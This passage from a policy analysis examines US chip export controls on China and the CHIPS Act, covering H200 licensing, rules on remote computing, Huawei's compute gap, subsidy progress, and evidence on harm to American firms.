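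Also in July, the administration reversed itself and allowed H20 sales. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), it then tried taking 15 percent of what Nvidia and AMD earned from AI chips in China. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips first had to come to the United States for laboratory testing and would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff on entry. Estevez said he would not have allowed the sales, because the H200 was "multiples better than the line that we had drawn".

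China then held back the chips itself. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August 2026, and Beijing approved them case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

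That week the administration also tightened the rules on rented computing. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a seller to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined score of 12 million, on the scale BIS uses for single chips. An A100 scores 4,992, so about 2,400 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into several small ones. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American-owned.

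By late 2026 the administration had kept parts of both "promote" and "protect". It had made the tax credit for chip factories more generous, but CEPA says it had "turned off the subsidy spigot". "Promote" had also come to include sales abroad. In announcing the November rule, BIS (2026) said the country was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" while protecting sensitive technologies. Raimondo had used "promote" in a similar way at MIT.

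On the "protect" side, the Trump administration still barred sales to China of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200. But it gave up Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead. Selling China chips one generation behind the best is very nearly the "sliding scale" approach that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

It also let trade diplomacy shape the controls, something Biden's officials said they had avoided. When critics asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

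Opponents of wider sales think China's dependence on American chips would not last. Estevez said that China habitually learns a technology, undercuts the market and then takes it over, so access would keep Chinese firms dependent only until they could manage alone. He added that if a Chinese model runs on American chips, "it's a Chinese stack at that point". Feith argued that market share in China is the wrong measure, since American chips could help Chinese firms train better models and build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries.

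Beijing's conduct is stronger evidence against Huang's case. It restricted H200 imports to reduce reliance on American technology, even while Chinese companies were short of computing power. American companies can't make Chinese buyers dependent on their chips if Beijing limits purchases to prevent that dependence. Huang's argument is stronger for countries without a large chip industry of their own, and Estevez did not object to big sales there as long as the buyers accepted rules on security and remote access.

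Congress may soon narrow the president's choices. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation newer than the H200.

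### The yard that kept growing

The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but it expanded its restrictions almost every year. Klumpp and Hensing concluded that another of Sullivan's phrases, "as large of a lead as possible", had always described the policy better. In their account, later updates reached well beyond the chips used to train and run AI models. The government also restricted American investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies, and moved to keep Chinese software and parts out of cars sold in the United States.

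The December 2024 controls show how one restriction led to another. Without the best lithography machines, Chinese factories had turned to multi-patterning, which prints a fine circuit in several passes on an older machine. The process is slow and ruins many chips, but a subsidised factory can tolerate this. BIS responded by widening its limits on equipment. By January 2025, Estevez said, it had put 120 Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List to deny them the parts they needed to copy foreign machines.

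The AI Diffusion Rule, issued a week before Biden left office, went furthest. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with terms that varied by group of countries. It also placed the first controls on the weights of some AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence, and larger buyers could qualify through agreements between governments or by passing a security review. Estevez insisted that the rule would not reduce the number of chips sold and was meant to make data centres adopt protections against theft and remote misuse.

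Industry and allied governments protested anyway. Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it.

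Feith believed that ending enforcement of the Diffusion Rule had opened a new gap. The rule had absorbed older limits on sales to Chinese companies outside China, so without enforcement, subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy Blackwell chips. At the end of May, BIS (2026) issued guidance telling exporters that the older requirement still applied and that they should keep seeking licences.

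The Chinese government objects to the controls as a whole. In July 2026, as Congress considered adding to them, it called American chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It has also restricted its own exports. In 2023 it limited sales of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and then of graphite, which is used in batteries. It later limited rare earths too. Estevez attributed the rare-earth limits to Trump's tariffs, but he acknowledged that China had "learned the playbook of chokepoints" by watching the United States.

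European concerns were mostly about consultation and scope. Klumpp and Hensing wrote that Washington had rarely consulted even its closest allies meaningfully, and had never made clear what counted as national security or which technologies were critical. They feared that the world was splitting into separate American and Chinese technology systems, which would force other countries to choose. They still thought it was reasonable for the United States to pursue a technological lead, and wanted it to win allies over by consulting them earlier and giving more countries access to civilian technology.

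Estevez replied in January 2025 that the administration's aim had stayed the same while the technology changed. He said the yard is "defined by the threat and the technology. And technology moves". BIS wrote its first rule before ChatGPT came out, got the chip threshold wrong, and then had to respond as Chinese firms found ways around it.

This is a fair account of the 2023 and December 2024 updates, which mostly closed gaps in existing controls. It is less convincing for the Diffusion Rule, which made many buyers in friendly countries seek American approval for the first time. Estevez's definition also sets no limit on the size of the yard, because if the goal is the largest possible lead, every successful Chinese workaround becomes a reason to restrict something else.

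## What the evidence shows about each half

There are ways around the export controls, and how much difference the controls made depends on whether one measures China's chips, the computing power its companies can use, or the quality of their AI models.

### Did the controls slow China?

The gap is widest in chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Somala and Bye think export controls restrict what Huawei most needs in order to grow.

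One of these is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. By then the processors themselves will also be a growing constraint, because Chinese factories can't make chips more advanced than the 5-to-7-nanometre class without the best lithography machines.

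A comparison of individual data centres supports the same conclusion. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China. They couldn't count the chips, so they used satellite photographs to examine the cooling units on the roofs. The type, size and number of these units indicate how much heat a building can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, and signs such as moving fans suggested that three were running.

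Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that Horinger probably contains about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

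The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Comparing these two sites doesn't show the gap between the two countries, since China may spread its chips more widely. But Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs in total by the end of March 2026. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, still far fewer than Colossus 2 alone has.

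The "H100-equivalent" is also a crude unit. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, it compares only the peak speed of chips and leaves out how fast they read memory and how well their software works.

*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. For now, this weakens Jensen Huang's warning that Huawei will take the customers Nvidia has to give up.

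Chinese companies can use far more computing power than China can make. Smuggled chips may have supplied about a third of the country's total by the end of 2025. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, gives a forecast that rented foreign servers will provide the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast dates from October, before the American rule on rented computing took effect.

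Legal sales could add even more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the controls, estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The gap in AI models is much smaller. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and some already run on Chinese hardware. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek is also planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, which would draw over three times the power the four Horinger buildings can supply to their computers.

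Training a new model on Chinese chips is harder than running an existing one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Some developers are trying to train on Chinese chips anyway. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

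Smuggled and rented chips are one reason Chinese models are so close to American ones despite the shortage. Another is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) gives two views of how much this matters, neither with a measurement. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

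If the official is right, Chinese companies would fall further behind without American models to learn from, and the controls may be working better than the small gap suggests. If distillation matters less, Chinese developers have learned to do nearly as well with much less computing power, and the controls have gained the United States only a few months.

Moonshot's expectations suggest that computing power does matter. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented Nvidia chips. The forecast implies that renting had so far protected Moonshot from much of the controls' effect.

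### Did the money rebuild American chipmaking?

By July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects. That was 89 percent of the money available, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Payment is slower because a company usually gets its money only after reaching a construction or production milestone. By April the department had paid out $13.1 billion, including $7.9 billion to Intel on special terms. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 percent of what the department had promised them.

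Those companies had completed 24 milestones, all by the contractual deadline and about half by the date they had originally expected. Another 125 were still in progress, and nine of these were running late.

TSMC's site in Arizona is the clearest success. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first factory, which makes 4-nanometre chips, was increasing production and contributing to profits. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second factory in late 2026 and into the third in September 2027. In December, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (AppleInsider, 2026) reported that the site was supplying Apple with chips at a rate of 100 million a year.

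Several large projects have fallen behind their original schedules, as these examples from the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) show:

| Factory | Original start of production | Revised start | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first) | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install the equipment |
| TSMC, Arizona (second) | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain funding, then demand for AI chips |
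| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |

TSMC's Arizona factory has begun to supply the advanced capacity that the United States lacked before the CHIPS Act, but neither GAO nor the Congressional Research Service gives the current U.S. share of advanced production. The research service's latest figure for all chips, about 10 percent of world capacity, is from 2022, before any CHIPS Act awards.

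In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's award into a 9.9 percent government stake in the company, then worth $8.9 billion. In return for the shares, the government agreed to release $5.7 billion from Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion from a separate programme to secure chips for the military. If Intel owns less than 51 percent of its manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share.

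The Commerce Department also dropped the unfinished milestones for Intel's six projects and declared all six complete, because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs. A project can therefore count as complete before its factory makes any chips, and Intel was still building the Ohio factory in June 2026. The government gained a valuable asset but gave up much of its control over what Intel builds with the money. Demand may now affect what Intel builds more than the contract does. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

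The research programme has gone much worse. Congress provided $11 billion for it, but the Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion and had spent only about $507 million when GAO reported. Most of the cancelled money was for Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the new national semiconductor centre. In August 2025 the department said creating Natcast had broken federal law. GAO found that the change of plan cost $64.1 million and that at least two years of planning were lost.

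The department has since given research money directly to companies. By July 2026 it had made three awards worth $900 million, all in exchange for shares, and Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reported four more in October. But GAO found no detailed plan for the research centre that Congress had required. The lack of a plan is a serious weakness in a strategy that officials described as running faster.

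Even where companies are building, the subsidies may not be the reason. TSMC announced its American plans in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act. But firms may have been counting on the money before Congress approved it. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021. TSMC also gave uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second factory, so the money probably affected at least the timing.

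Demand for AI chips has probably contributed more to the recent acceleration. A TSMC executive gave it as the reason for bringing the second factory forward from 2028 to 2027. Worldwide chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher by value than a year earlier, which gave chipmakers a strong reason to expand somewhere. Demand is a weaker explanation for why they would choose the United States, where building costs more than in East Asia. Subsidies and tariffs can help explain that choice.

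In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that tariffs were a better incentive than the CHIPS Act, which he wanted it to repeal. TSMC and Micron later announced larger investments, but both also had CHIPS awards and growing demand, so their decisions can't show whether tariffs, the awards or demand mattered most.

The larger investments brought both companies' awards below 4 percent of their total spending. The tax credit is worth much more, at 35 percent of eligible spending. Michel (2026) argues in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* that the credit has become a subsidy for data centres and that Congress should let it expire. This argument is strong if AI demand would have paid for the same American factories without the credit, but weaker if the companies would have built them in Taiwan or South Korea.

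### Did "protect" drain "promote"?

Critics of the controls feared that American firms would lose Chinese revenue and cut research. The best evidence of lost revenue comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on one of its restricted lists. Matching the lists to a database of business relationships produced a sample of 156 suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022.

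The researchers estimated how each supplier's shares would normally have moved with the market. In the 20 days after an announcement, the shares fell an average of 2.5 percent below that level, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for the whole group.

They then compared suppliers with similar-sized firms in the same industries that exported to China but had no customers on the lists. The comparison covered the three years before and after a listing. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, while their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. The suppliers also dropped some Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and did not make up for the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese firms adjusted more easily, replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones.

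These losses are substantial, but the study covers many industries and its share-price and financial data end in 2022, so it provides little evidence about the October 2022 chip controls. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which can change. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. They suggested pairing controls with policies that increase domestic demand for the restricted products, and described the CHIPS Act as consistent with that aim. New factories need chipmaking tools but take years to build.

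Research spending has held up so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* followed 30 large chip companies, grouping them by what their managers had told investors about the controls. Companies affected by the October 2022 rule spent 68 percent more on research in the two years after it than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27 percent more. *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity* (Compton 2026), an undergraduate thesis, found no significant effect on research spending.

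ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate, but for a policy that Washington has not adopted. ITIF calculates that if American firms lost all their chip sales to China, their revenue would fall by about $77 billion a year and their research spending by about $14 billion, assuming they kept spending 17.7 percent of revenue on research. In ITIF's mildest scenario, where they lose a tenth of their Chinese sales, the same assumption implies a cut of about $1.4 billion, or 2.4 percent of the industry's 2024 research spending.

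The CSIS result doesn't prove that the controls were harmless, because the 2022 rule targeted AI technology and so affected the companies that gained most from the AI boom. Nvidia, the extreme case, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the total.

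A boom like this can hide a real loss. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of chips a year, including $10 billion in China. Then export controls end its Chinese sales while demand doubles everywhere. The company now sells $80 billion a year, 60 percent more than before, and can easily afford more research. But it would have sold $100 billion without the controls, so they have reduced its annual sales by $20 billion.

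The loss could also be close to zero. If Nvidia can make only $80 billion worth of chips and has other buyers for all of them, losing China costs it little until supply catches up with demand. How much it has lost therefore depends partly on how many more chips TSMC and Nvidia's other suppliers could have made.

Evidence from outside the AI boom suggests that export controls can harm domestic firms in unintended ways. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examines American restrictions on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as Washington intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

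CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed researchers, argues that export controls should be judged by whether American firms keep their position relative to foreign competitors, and therefore by whether allies block the same sales, rather than by lost profit. By that standard, acting alone appears to hurt American firms. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission study, found that American chip exports fell significantly after unilateral controls, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported significantly more chipmaking equipment.

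### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, or how much companies would have invested in the United States without the subsidies. The timing makes both especially hard to estimate, because the CHIPS Act, the first chip rule and the release of ChatGPT all came within four months in 2022. Comparing the years before and after mixes the effects of both policies with the start of the AI boom.

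Researchers can compare affected firms with unaffected ones, as the New York Fed and CSIS studies did, but they cannot observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. Beijing's push for a domestic chip industry began before 2022, so the industry's failures and successes both have several possible causes. Even at the company level, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, noted that there was little evidence on how the controls affected the finances of the Chinese firms they targeted.

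Recent policy changes may provide better tests. If the November 2026 rule actually cuts off rented chips, Moonshot's next few releases will show whether its forecast was right. A sharp fall in new chip factory projects in 2027, after the tax credit's deadline for starting construction, would suggest the credit had mattered. But companies may hurry to break ground before the deadline, which would make the fall larger than the credit's effect.
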